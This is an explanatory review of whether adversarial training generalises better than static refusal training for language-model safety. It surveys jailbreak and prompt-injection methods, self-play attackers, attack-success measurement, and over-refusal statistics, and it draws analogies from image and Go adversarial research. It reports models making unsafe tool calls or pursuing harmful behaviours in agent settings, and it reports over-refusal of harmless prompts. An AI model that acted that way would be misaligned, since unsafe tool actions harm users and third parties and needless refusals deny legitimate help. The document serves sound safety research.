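# Does adversarial training under realistic pressure generalise better than refusal training on fixed prompts?

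## The two kinds of training and what it means for safety to generalise

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. This stage isn't designed to teach them to refuse harmful requests, so developers add safety training afterwards, which takes two broad forms. In static refusal training, developers collect harmful prompts before training starts and teach the model to refuse them or answer them safely. In adversarial training, an attacker, usually another language model, searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs.

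Neither kind of training can cover everything people will type. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its training taught it to refuse, and people keep inventing new ones. Companies also connect these models to email, files and payment systems, where a failure can be an action as well as text. It therefore matters how well each kind of training generalises, meaning how well it holds up on attacks and situations it did not include. It sounds plausible that training against an attacker who adapts, in realistic and stressful scenarios, prepares a model better than a fixed list of bad questions. That idea combines several claims, which need to be separated before evidence can test them.

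### From examples to rewards

Safety training usually starts with supervised examples. The developer shows the model a prompt together with a good answer, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the good answer becomes more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the common recipe: take ordinary instructions with helpful answers, mix in harmful prompts with refusals, and train on the lot. It cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a mixture with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

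loss = α × (loss on refusals of harmful prompts) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more emphasis on safety but may reduce usefulness, so even the simplest version of the method involves the trade-off that recurs throughout this subject.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did both stages for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model received each prompt with the written safety policy for its category and produced some reasoning and an answer. A judge model threw out unsafe answers, and the new model learned from the rest without seeing the policy text. In the reinforcement stage, each answer got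 a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward was their product, h × s, so clearly unsafe answers get no reward and curt refusals get little.

OpenAI rewarded its earlier models for refusing or complying correctly, and Yuan and colleagues explain why the company moved away from this. One of those models, o3, refused an openly malicious request but fully answered a neutrally worded request for the same information. It had learned to react to the prompt's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise.

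### Fixed prompts and moving attackers

Static and adversarial training differ in where the prompts come from. Either can use supervised examples, reinforcement learning or both, so reinforcement learning on prompts fixed in advance is still static refusal training.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) used a static pipeline to train the small open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. They generated 40,293 harmful prompts by working down from topic to subtopic to a request in the voice of a particular persona. They instructed the model to write refusals, and a second model checked that each one really was a refusal. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the prompts paired with their accepted refusals. With a single try per prompt, 19.88% of the prompts, quite possibly the hardest ones, produced no acceptable refusal and would have dropped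 out of the training set. Retries under stronger instructions cut that to 0.20%. The pipeline is careful, but it doesn't use the trained model's remaining mistakes to choose new prompts.

Adversarial training closes that loop. In Self-RedTeam, a method that Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) present in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one round goes like this:

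1. The attacker receives a seed prompt, which is either harmful or a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.
2. It rewrites the seed. A harmful seed becomes stealthier, and a harmless seed becomes more alarming to look at while staying harmless.
3. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. Classifiers judge whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
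5. The defender gains reward for a harmless answer, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gains when the defender gets these wrong, and also for keeping the intent of the seed.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the next round begins with a changed attacker and a changed defender.

This is self-play, in which the attacker and defender train at the same time, each against the current version of the other. In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both parts. Theorists write the contest as a min-max problem, with each side optimising against the other's best move. Without the harmless seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

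Many methods fall between training on a fixed list of prompts and full self-play. A developer can use a frozen attacker, which writes attacks but does not train as the defender improves, or can train the attacker first and the defender afterwards. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, collected about 800 rewrites that had beaten the original model, and then trained the defender on these together with the original harmful prompts. Those attacks targeted the model's real weaknesses, but they did not change while the defender learned. "Adversarial" training therefore covers a range of methods, and a result for one need not hold for another.

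### Two variables, four combinations

Whether the attacks adapt is one variable. The other is the situation in which the model meets them. A plain request is somebody asking a chatbot for something it should not provide. In a pressure scenario, goals, threats, persuasion or a long conversation push the model towards misconduct, often while it is doing a job with tools. The two variables can move separately, and developers have trained models in all four combinations:

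- Fixed data with plain requests: the political refusal set of López-Ávila and colleagues, in which the prompts are ordinary chat messages from a list.
- Adaptive attacks with plain requests: Self-RedTeam. The wording of the attacks keeps changing, but the defender is always a chatbot answering a message.
- Fixed data with pressure scenarios: Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic generated scenarios that give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the bait. No attacker adjusted the scenarios in response to the model.
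- Adaptive attacks in realistic settings: OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*, is an attacker that trains alongside its defenders and plants text in the emails, web pages and files that they handle as agents.

If a model trained in OpenAI's set-up is more robust than one trained on a list of chat prompts, the cause could be the adaptive attacker or the realistic tasks, and that comparison alone cannot show which. Training on realistic tasks and training under pressure also differ somewhat. The planted text in OpenAI's tasks is mostly prompt injection, meaning text meant to make a model follow instructions from a source it should not obey. A model can resist prompt injection and still give in to a tempting goal of its own.

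### Four things "generalise" can mean

"Generalise", like "adversarial", can mean several things. A model's safety can generalise to new harmful topics, to new attack families (groups of attacks that work in the same way, such as role-play framing or gradual escalation), to new settings, or to an attacker who adapts to the finished model. Success at one of these is only weak evidence of success at the others.

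Generalising to new topics looks easy for refusal training, but in one study much of the apparent gain may come from the model refusing more often, even when requests are harmless. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on refusals of political prompts, and its rate of unsafe answers on three much broader harm benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. Its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are worded to resemble harmful requests, rose from 2% to 74%. The researchers say that the gain in safety cannot be separated from this rise in false refusals.

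Most papers test defences against new attack families. Markasserithodi and colleagues evaluated their defender on five attack methods held out of its training, and a graded measure of harmful content in its answers fell by 43.2% on average. The reduction was only 20% to 28% against PAIR, one of the five, which rewrites its prompt in response to the defender's refusals. TAP, another of the five, also refines its prompts using the defender's replies, yet it was among the attacks that the training weakened most. An attack's ability to adapt therefore does not alone explain how well the defence carried over.

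Models can comply with harmful requests they would refuse in chat when they have access to tools, even without jailbreak-style pressure. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, once in plain chat and once with tools available, such as one for placing trades or retrieving patient records. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. A third version added jailbreak-style pressure to the tools, which separates the effect of the pressure from that of the setting. Pressure raised the worst model's figure from 52% to 66% and another's from 29% to 35%, left two unchanged and slightly lowered the fifth. Most of the unsafe behaviour therefore came from adding the tools or from naming them in the prompts, two changes that were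 made together.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) had already reported the same kind of gap. It also cites a browser agent built on GPT-4o that pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. Anthropic's experience suggests a reason. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all the harmlessness training for Claude 4 was chat without tool calls, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but was not enough for agents.

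The last kind of attacker studies the finished model. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested two models, with and without defences, first on a fixed benchmark and then against an attacking model that had up to ten attempts at each harmful behaviour. Attack success rates were 8 to 40 percentage points higher in the second test. On Llama-3.1-8B, two defences had similar attack success rates on the fixed prompts (8.0% and 7.0%) but very different rates against the attacking model (16.3% and 31.3%). These defences wrap or check the prompt and response and involve no training, so the result is about how to test a model rather than how to train one, but it applies to any defence that has only been tested on a fixed list of prompts.

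In the same study, most of an adaptive attacker's advantage came from trying again rather than from reading the model's replies. On a sample of 100 behaviours, an attacker that could read the undefended model's replies succeeded on 72, and one that knew only that its previous attempts had failed succeeded on 70. With the strongest defence in place, the figures were 48 and 41, a gap that could be due to chance. The strictest test goes well beyond ten tries by training an attacker from scratch against the defended model after that model's training has ended.

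### Why an average can mislead

Nearly all of this evidence is reported as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or target behaviours on which the model does what the attacker wants. The two denominators give very different numbers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that published rates usually count target behaviours, and that papers differ in how many tries each behaviour gets. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They found a well-known comparison of two attacks, 89% against 31%, in which the 89% was based on 392 responses per request and the 31% on one.

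An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between two kinds of training. Suppose an attacker can put a harmful request in ten different framings. Model A was trained heavily against one framing, and fails 1% of the time in that framing and 40% in each of the other nine. Model B was trained more broadly, and fails 5% of the time in five framings and 20% in the other five.

| | Model A | Model B |
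|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in its best framing | 1% | 5% |
| Average over ten framings | 36.1% | 12.5% |
| At least one failure when the attacker tries all ten | 99.0% | 74.6% |

Anyone who tests only the framing that A trained on will prefer A. Averaged over all the framings, B looks nearly three times as safe. If an attacker tries every framing once, with independent outcomes, the probability of getting through is 1 − 0.99 × 0.6⁹, or 99.0%, for A and 1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.8⁵, or 74.6%, for B. B is still better, but its 12.5% average makes it sound much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

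The calculation assumes that failures under different framings are independent. If the failures all fell on the same requests, trying ten framings would gain the attacker nothing over using the most effective one, and the rates would be 40% and 20%. Real models fall somewhere between these cases. *MixAT* (Dékány et al., 2025) tested a model trained with R2D2, an adversarial training method that generates new attacks from one family, machine-optimised suffixes, throughout training. Attacks from that family then succeeded 0% of the time, while persuasive rephrasings succeeded 65% of the time. The average success rate across direct requests and six attack methods was about 21%, but at least one of the seven worked on 77.5% of the requests. Independent outcomes would have given about 87%, so the failures overlapped, though not by much. Here, adversarial training with an adapting attack produced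 something close to Model A.

### The other error

The same R2D2 model scored 33.6% on the safe prompts of XSTest, compared with 98.8% for the undefended model. The lower score reflects over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. An attack success rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, because a useless model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

Applying one training method more strongly tends to make a model safer but also increases over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *TRACE* (2026) reports results from varying the strength of a training penalty meant to protect Llama-3.1-8B in long conversations. As the penalty increased, average attack success fell from 31.32% to 23.63%, while refusal of safe prompts rose from 12.15% to 47.52%, compared with 5.48% in the original model. This relation disappears across different models. *The Refusal–Compliance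 Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless requests but still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. Neither rate can be inferred from the other, so a fair comparison of two kinds of training has to report both.

Measured over-refusal also depends on the choice of harmless prompts. The *CHASE* defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, but it refused more of the XSTest prompts than before, especially those with the kind of fictional or role-play framing its attacker had learned to use. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the general problem for encoded prompts, where an attacker disguises the text of a request. Over-refusal tests use plain harmless prompts and attack tests use disguised harmful ones, so a model that refuses anything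 in disguise passes both. The remedy is to disguise harmless prompts in the same way and count the refusals. Self-RedTeam uses a version of this in training by rewriting harmless seed prompts to look dangerous.

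## What the theory predicts

The min-max problem behind adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers. These had an odd weakness: changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make them give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training a classifier by solving

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ from D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

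- θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is an image and y its correct label. D is the distribution that such pairs come from, and E is the average over it.
- δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In their experiments, the attacker could move every pixel up or down by a small fixed amount.
- L is the loss, a number that is large when the model gets the altered image x + δ wrong.

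The inner max is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that increases the loss most. The outer min is the training, which adjusts the model to reduce that loss. If the attacker can't change anything, the max disappears and leaves ordinary training on fixed examples, such as static refusal training.

Nobody can try every δ in S, so Mądry and colleagues searched for one that gives a high loss. The search starts at a random point in S, takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves S. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together. They took this as evidence that other attackers who follow the loss gradient would do little better. They also found that a network needs more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean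 images.

If the loss is small for every change in S, no allowed attack works on examples like those in D. An adaptive attacker in training searches S more thoroughly, and covering realistic or pressured situations requires including them in D. However thorough the training was, the formula gives no guarantee for attacks outside S or situations outside D.

### When the change is a sentence

A limit on δ makes sense for images, because without one an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the model would be right to answer "dog". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a harmful answer is wrong whatever the prompt was. The set S is then effectively all text.

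Searching S also gets harder. A pixel can change by a tiny amount in the direction the gradient gives, but there are no intermediate values between two words. Rando and colleagues describe optimisation over text as close to random search, and when they wrote, human experts still found worse failures than automated methods did. The loss is also harder to specify, because "harmful answer" lacks the exact definition that "wrong label" has. Researchers therefore substitute something they can compute, such as the probability that the model starts its reply with an agreeable phrase, or another language model's verdict on the reply.

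In practice, S is whatever text the attacker writes during training. For language models, the training generalises if a low loss on that text carries over to text the attacker did not write.

### The price of robustness

One reason for doubt is that robust learning can need far more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a very simple setting in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Each example is a list of d numbers, scattered around a centre point for one class and around its mirror image for the other. At the noise level they chose, a single labelled example is enough to build a classifier with at least 99% accuracy. If an attacker can shift every number by up to ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as ε²√d, and no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

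A classifier built from one example copies that example's noise into its weights. This does little harm on a new example, because errors in different coordinates mostly cancel. An attacker prevents this by pushing every coordinate in the direction that hurts the classifier, gaining a little from each weight, including the part that is noise. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, and the attacker loses this advantage once n reaches about ε²√d.

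The proof requires only one fixed shift per class, chosen without looking at the classifier, so the extra data is necessary even when the attack doesn't adapt. An attacker in the training loop targets the model's weaknesses, but it also supplies many new and varied examples. A large enough fixed collection of attacks might therefore give some of the same benefit as adversarial training.

Resisting attacks doesn't always require more data. Schmidt and colleagues showed that when the inputs are binary, a classifier that first rounds each number to +1 or −1 needs no more data to resist attacks than to classify clean inputs. But on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their network resisted attacks on its training images almost perfectly, yet correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of clean ones.

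Making a model more robust to one attack can also make it less robust to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a task with one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Each weak clue leans slightly towards the label and is otherwise noise. If there are 10,000 weak clues with an average lean of 0.02, their sum is about +200 or −200, give or take 100, and its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

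An attacker allowed to shift every clue by 0.04 can move that sum by 400 and reverse it, while barely changing the strong clue. An attacker allowed changes that add up to 2, divided among the clues in any way, can flip the strong clue but can move the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore withstands the first attack and fails against the second, and a classifier that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is as bad as always guessing the same class.

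On real images the conflict was milder. Training against several attacks usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against each one alone. The same paper also proved that, in its setting, an attacker who combines a small rotation with pixel noise fools certain linear classifiers more often than an attacker who must pick one or the other. People who write jailbreaks routinely combine methods, for example by putting an encoded request inside a role-play.

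The impossibility result assumes that no clue survives both attacks. Language may offer one, since an attacker who disguises a request still needs an answer to the original question, and a model could identify the request by working out what the answer would be used for. A trade-off between attack families is therefore possible for language models but not inevitable. In a trade-off, training against one family makes the model more vulnerable to another, whereas in a failure to transfer, the training leaves that vulnerability unchanged. The R2D2 model's weakness to persuasive rephrasings could be either, and only a comparison with the same model before adversarial training would show which.

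### The equilibrium theorem

Self-play replaces the fixed set S with a second player that chooses the attacks. Liu and colleagues support their Self-RedTeam method with a theorem about the outcome of this game.

The attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a reward model gives the exchange a score between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more, with a bare refusal at exactly zero. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it, so one side's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can do better by changing their own strategy alone. By the theorem, a defender at equilibrium gives a response that scores at least zero to every possible prompt. The proof is short:

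1. Let V be the average score at equilibrium.
2. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which scores zero whatever the attacker sends. At equilibrium no switch helps the defender, so V is at least zero.
3. Suppose the defender's score on some prompt p were below zero. The attacker could then send p every time and push the average below zero, and so below V.
4. At equilibrium no switch helps the attacker either, so there is no such prompt.

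A model that refuses every prompt can satisfy the theorem. If there is at least one prompt for which no response scores better than a refusal, then an attacker who always sends that prompt and a defender who always refuses are in equilibrium. The theorem covers only safety, so helpfulness has to come from another part of the training.

Language models sample their responses, so a prompt with a positive average score can still occasionally get an unsafe response. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Liu and colleagues in *MAGIC*. It applies only to prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. On the prompts it does send, the defender would gain by replacing any unsafe response with a refusal, so at equilibrium the defender never responds unsafely to them.

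Wen and colleagues close the gap with a stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy must be the best possible for every prompt, including those nobody sends. Such a defender never gives an unsafe response, because shifting probability from that response to a refusal would always raise its score. But this condition assumes most of what one would like to prove. It doesn't depend on the attacker, so any training method, including static refusal training, would have the same guarantee if it reached the best response to every possible prompt. Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for language models, and their algorithm trains the defender only on prompts that the current attacker writes, so its behaviour on other prompts still depends on how well that training generalises.

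### Do the premises hold?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one. Learning in a zero-sum game can cycle forever, as it does when two rock-paper-scissors players each switch to whatever beats the other's last move. They note as an encouraging sign that the defender's share of harmless responses levelled off near 100% during training, but this would also happen if the attacker had stopped producing new kinds of attack. Their finished models still give harmful answers on standard attack benchmarks, so training had not reached the equilibrium.

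In step 3 of the proof, the attacker can switch to any prompt, but in actual training it must work from a seed prompt and is penalised for drifting from the original model. Reinforcement learning also works only with text the model samples, even though the model assigns a tiny probability to almost any text. Long conversations and text hidden in a tool's output never occur in this game. Self-RedTeam uses one set of parameters for both players, whereas the theorem assumes each can choose its strategy freely. Wen and colleagues argue that the opposing goals interfere with each other during training, and they use two separate models.

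"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the reward model. If the reward model fails to detect some kind of harmful answer, a defender at equilibrium may give that answer freely. Rando and colleagues list known problems with model judges of this kind: they sometimes disagree with people, attackers can fool them, and many count any non-refusal as a success for the attacker. Liu and colleagues still found gains when they checked their results with judges not used in training, which is good evidence that the improvement is real. But the theorem requires a judge that is right about every prompt, including those an attacker finds by searching for failures, and that is a much stronger condition.

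The added reward terms cause a different problem. Self-RedTeam rewards both players for using the required format and the attacker for staying faithful to the seed, so the players' rewards no longer cancel. An attacker might then pass up a prompt that beats the defender because sending it would lose the bonus, and step 3 fails. Liu and colleagues answer that the extra terms are rules about which strategies the players may use, with the zero-sum score left intact, and that large enough penalties approximate such rules. This mostly works, but one of their example rules forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which excludes the refuse-everything defender that step 2 relies on. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely would repair the proof, provided every prompt has at least one permitted response that scores zero or more. The version by Wen and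 colleagues avoids the zero-sum difficulty because its proof uses only the defender's rewards.

### How far training on short attacks can reach

The equilibrium theorem can't quantify generalisation, but another line of theory can for one family of attacks, adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string of words or fragments, often gibberish, that a search algorithm adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. Longer suffixes tend to be stronger, but they take a lot of compute to find during training. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the training suffixes need to be.

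They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Their model is a linear transformer, a one-layer simplification of the networks behind chatbots. The prompt contains N pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the model has to predict. The attacker appends M more pairs and may shift each of their inputs by a limited amount. If training uses M_train such pairs and the test uses M_test, the error under attack is at most of the order

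d + d²/N + N² × M_test² / M_train⁴

where d is the number of dimensions of each input. The last term stays the same as long as √M_test / M_train does. Training at length 10 then does for attacks of length 100 what training at length 20 does for attacks of length 400. In general, protection against length M takes training at a length of about √M.

This upper bound on the error is loose. The full bound in the paper never falls below 2Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) measures the spread of the inputs, while a model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero has an expected error of ½Tr(Λ). The bound therefore cannot show that the trained model does better than always predicting zero. The useful part of the result is the scaling, which experiments can test.

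Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five chat models, training with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attacking with suffixes of up to 120. When the test used the same search method as the training, attack success rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training with 20-token suffixes cut attack success by at least 30% in every setting. The relationship was less consistent for other suffix methods. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 for one method and zero for another, and in some cases attack success was too close to zero to show a pattern.

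Training on longer suffixes did not improve the defence against PAIR, an attack that rewrites the whole request in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% before training to between 42% and 55% afterwards, and within that range it was highest after training on the longest suffixes. Suffix training therefore helped against a different kind of attack, but the square-root rule seems to apply only to suffix attacks.

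Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extended the analysis to continuous attacks, which alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts each token. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* reports that these attacks take far less computation than a search over words. In the simplified model, training with larger changes to the embeddings lowers the bound on the error under input attacks, even though no user can type an altered embedding. The bound has ε⁴ in its denominator, where ε is the largest change to an embedding during training.

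Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model suggests how this happens. With the embedding held fixed, a larger ε shrinks the model's predictions towards zero. The model becomes hard to mislead because its prompt has less effect on its output, which is uncomfortably close to refusing everything. Continuous training also lowered a measure of answer quality in all six real models they tried, from 91% to 16% in the worst case. They kept ε at a single value, so they did not test the theory's main prediction.

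These models leave out most of what makes jailbreaks difficult. They predict numbers, so they contain no harmful or harmless requests and no intent to conceal. The attacker can only make one kind of disturbance longer or larger, not invent another. Liu and Wen's games add harm and refusal through a judge's score, but neither theorem deals with tools or a goal that tempts the model to misbehave, and none of this work has a variable for pressure.

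### Predictions to test

The theory is too idealised to settle which training is better, but it does give experiments something to look for:

- Adversarial training should help most against attacks that resemble its training attacks, and less as the resemblance fades. Within the suffix family, doubling the training length should protect against suffixes about four times as long.
- Some attack families left out of training may become more effective than they were before it, and combinations of familiar attacks may get through where each one alone fails.
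- The advantage over static training should shrink when the static set contains as many attacks, and as many kinds of attack, as the adaptive attacker produced. Whatever advantage remains is the better measure of what adapting adds.
- If self-play ends near its equilibrium, a fresh attacker, trained from scratch against the finished model, should find almost nothing. If it succeeds often, at least one of the theorem's premises has failed.
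- Without harmless prompts in training, stronger attacks should produce more over-refusal.
- Training against attacks in chat gives no guarantee for a model that has a tempting goal and access to tools, and training on fixed pressure scenarios gives none against an attacker who adapts. Either may still carry over in practice, but the theory supplies no reason to expect it.

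## Earlier evidence from image recognition, text classification and Go

Researchers have also tried adversarial training on image classifiers, a filter for violent fiction and programs that play Go. These experiments didn't involve pressure or realistic tasks, so they only help compare adaptive attacks with fixed ones. Some of the results are easier to interpret than those from chatbots, because a photograph has a correct label and a game of Go has a winner, which leaves little room to argue about whether an attack worked.

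### Image classifiers

The fastest attack on an image classifier takes a single step. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the loss, then changes every pixel in that direction by the maximum allowed. Mądry and colleagues compared training on this attack with training on their multi-step search, using CIFAR10. A large network trained on single-step attacks classified 95% of test images correctly under single-step attacks and 0% under multi-step ones. The same network trained on multi-step attacks got 56% right under single-step attacks and 46% under multi-step ones. Testing only with single-step attacks would therefore have made the less robust network look better.

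The single-step attack did adapt, because training recomputed it for each batch of images against the current network, but it was too weak. An attacker in the training loop therefore isn't enough if it misses most of what a better one would find. Attacks computed once and stored have the further problem that they target a network that training has since changed.

Multi-step training has held up fairly well against the kind of attack it was built for. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a newer type of image network, reports that accuracy under attack stayed roughly stable as the attack went from 10 steps to 50. On a set of house-number photographs, the best adversarially trained network still got about 69% right. Adversarial training lost its lead under an attack that limits the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy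 copies of an image and takes a vote, scored highest under that attack, at 72.58%. But the same network without a defence scored only slightly lower, so the attack was probably too weak to rank the defences.

Attacks of a different kind from those used in training are a bigger problem. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test made up of such attacks, including simulated fog and snow. The defences of the time gave little protection against them, as the theory would predict.

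A network can memorise its training data even when strong attacks are recomputed at every step. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a network's error on attacked test images during training. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the 100th pass through the data, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Stopping training early worked about as well as nearly all of the more elaborate methods that others had proposed. The new attacks at each step were all built from the same set of images. Self-play methods that keep rewriting the same pool of seed prompts could overfit in the same way, and a falling attack success rate during training wouldn't reveal it.

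### A filter for violent stories

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried adversarial training on text, with human attackers and no limit on how much they could change (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model added one sentence to each three-sentence excerpt from fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. The researchers wanted to eliminate cases where the classifier let an injury through.

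The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts, none of them written to fool it. The team then ran three rounds of attack:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand and submitted those that the classifier scored as safe. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased these passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
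3. Contractors edited passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each one lowered the classifier's score. This added 4,904.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far, removing one ordinary excerpt for each attack added. All four classifiers were therefore trained on the same number of examples, so any gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount. The attackers could adapt, but slowly, because the team switched to an updated classifier only partway through each of the two rounds with contractors.

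Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers. With the tool, they needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. The comparison without the tool used a small sample, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 times.

Some of this protection carried over between kinds of attack. Finding each failure with tools took longer with each successive classifier, although only the last had been trained on tool-assisted attacks. The passages that beat the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were old ones rather than new ones created by training. The results showed no sign of the trade-off between robustness to different attacks that Tramèr and Boneh's theorem allows for. The last classifier also wrongly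 blocked slightly fewer harmless continuations than the first (24.5% against 25.5%), so its robustness didn't come from blocking more harmless text.

Performance on ordinary stories did not measurably improve. In a new sample of 100,033 excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the first and last classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the failure rate. The last classifier also still failed under attack. Ziegler and colleagues judged the failures that contractors found later to be somewhat milder, often with injuries that the text only implied. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures with direct and serious injuries.

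Redwood's researchers later became more pessimistic about the project. They concluded that the classifier had been too small to learn much from the attacks, and suspected that much of the measured gain came from recognising telltale signs of the contractors' edits. If so, new attackers with different habits might have found the classifier no harder to beat than the original.

The team had also tried and failed to train a language model to write the attacks. They had no automatic way to check whether a passage really contained an injury, and the model's attacks were too similar. Newer methods such as Self-RedTeam use another model as the judge, which avoids the first problem, but their attacks could still be too similar.

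### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program when these studies began, learned mainly by playing against itself. It picks each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. It plays better with more search, which is measured in visits. The December 2023 version is superhuman with just 64 visits per move.

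*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then to surround and capture the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary otherwise played Go very badly and lost to human amateurs.

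A ring is an easy shape to describe, and people can teach a novice to defend against the attack. It therefore looked like a weakness that training should be able to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing it:

- Training on hand-built positions, which corresponds roughly to training on a fixed list of attacks.
- Nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns to train against each other's latest version.
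- Replacing the type of neural network inside the program.

After each defence, they trained new adversaries against the finished program. The table shows how often the new adversaries won when the defender used different amounts of search. A dash means the main results include no figure.

| Defence | New adversary | Kind of attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
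| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | Not cyclic | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Continuous | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Big | Cyclic | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth-round | Cyclic | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Atari | Cyclic | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds of training | Stall | Cyclic | 91% | 5% | – |
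| Different network | Transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

### Training on hand-built positions

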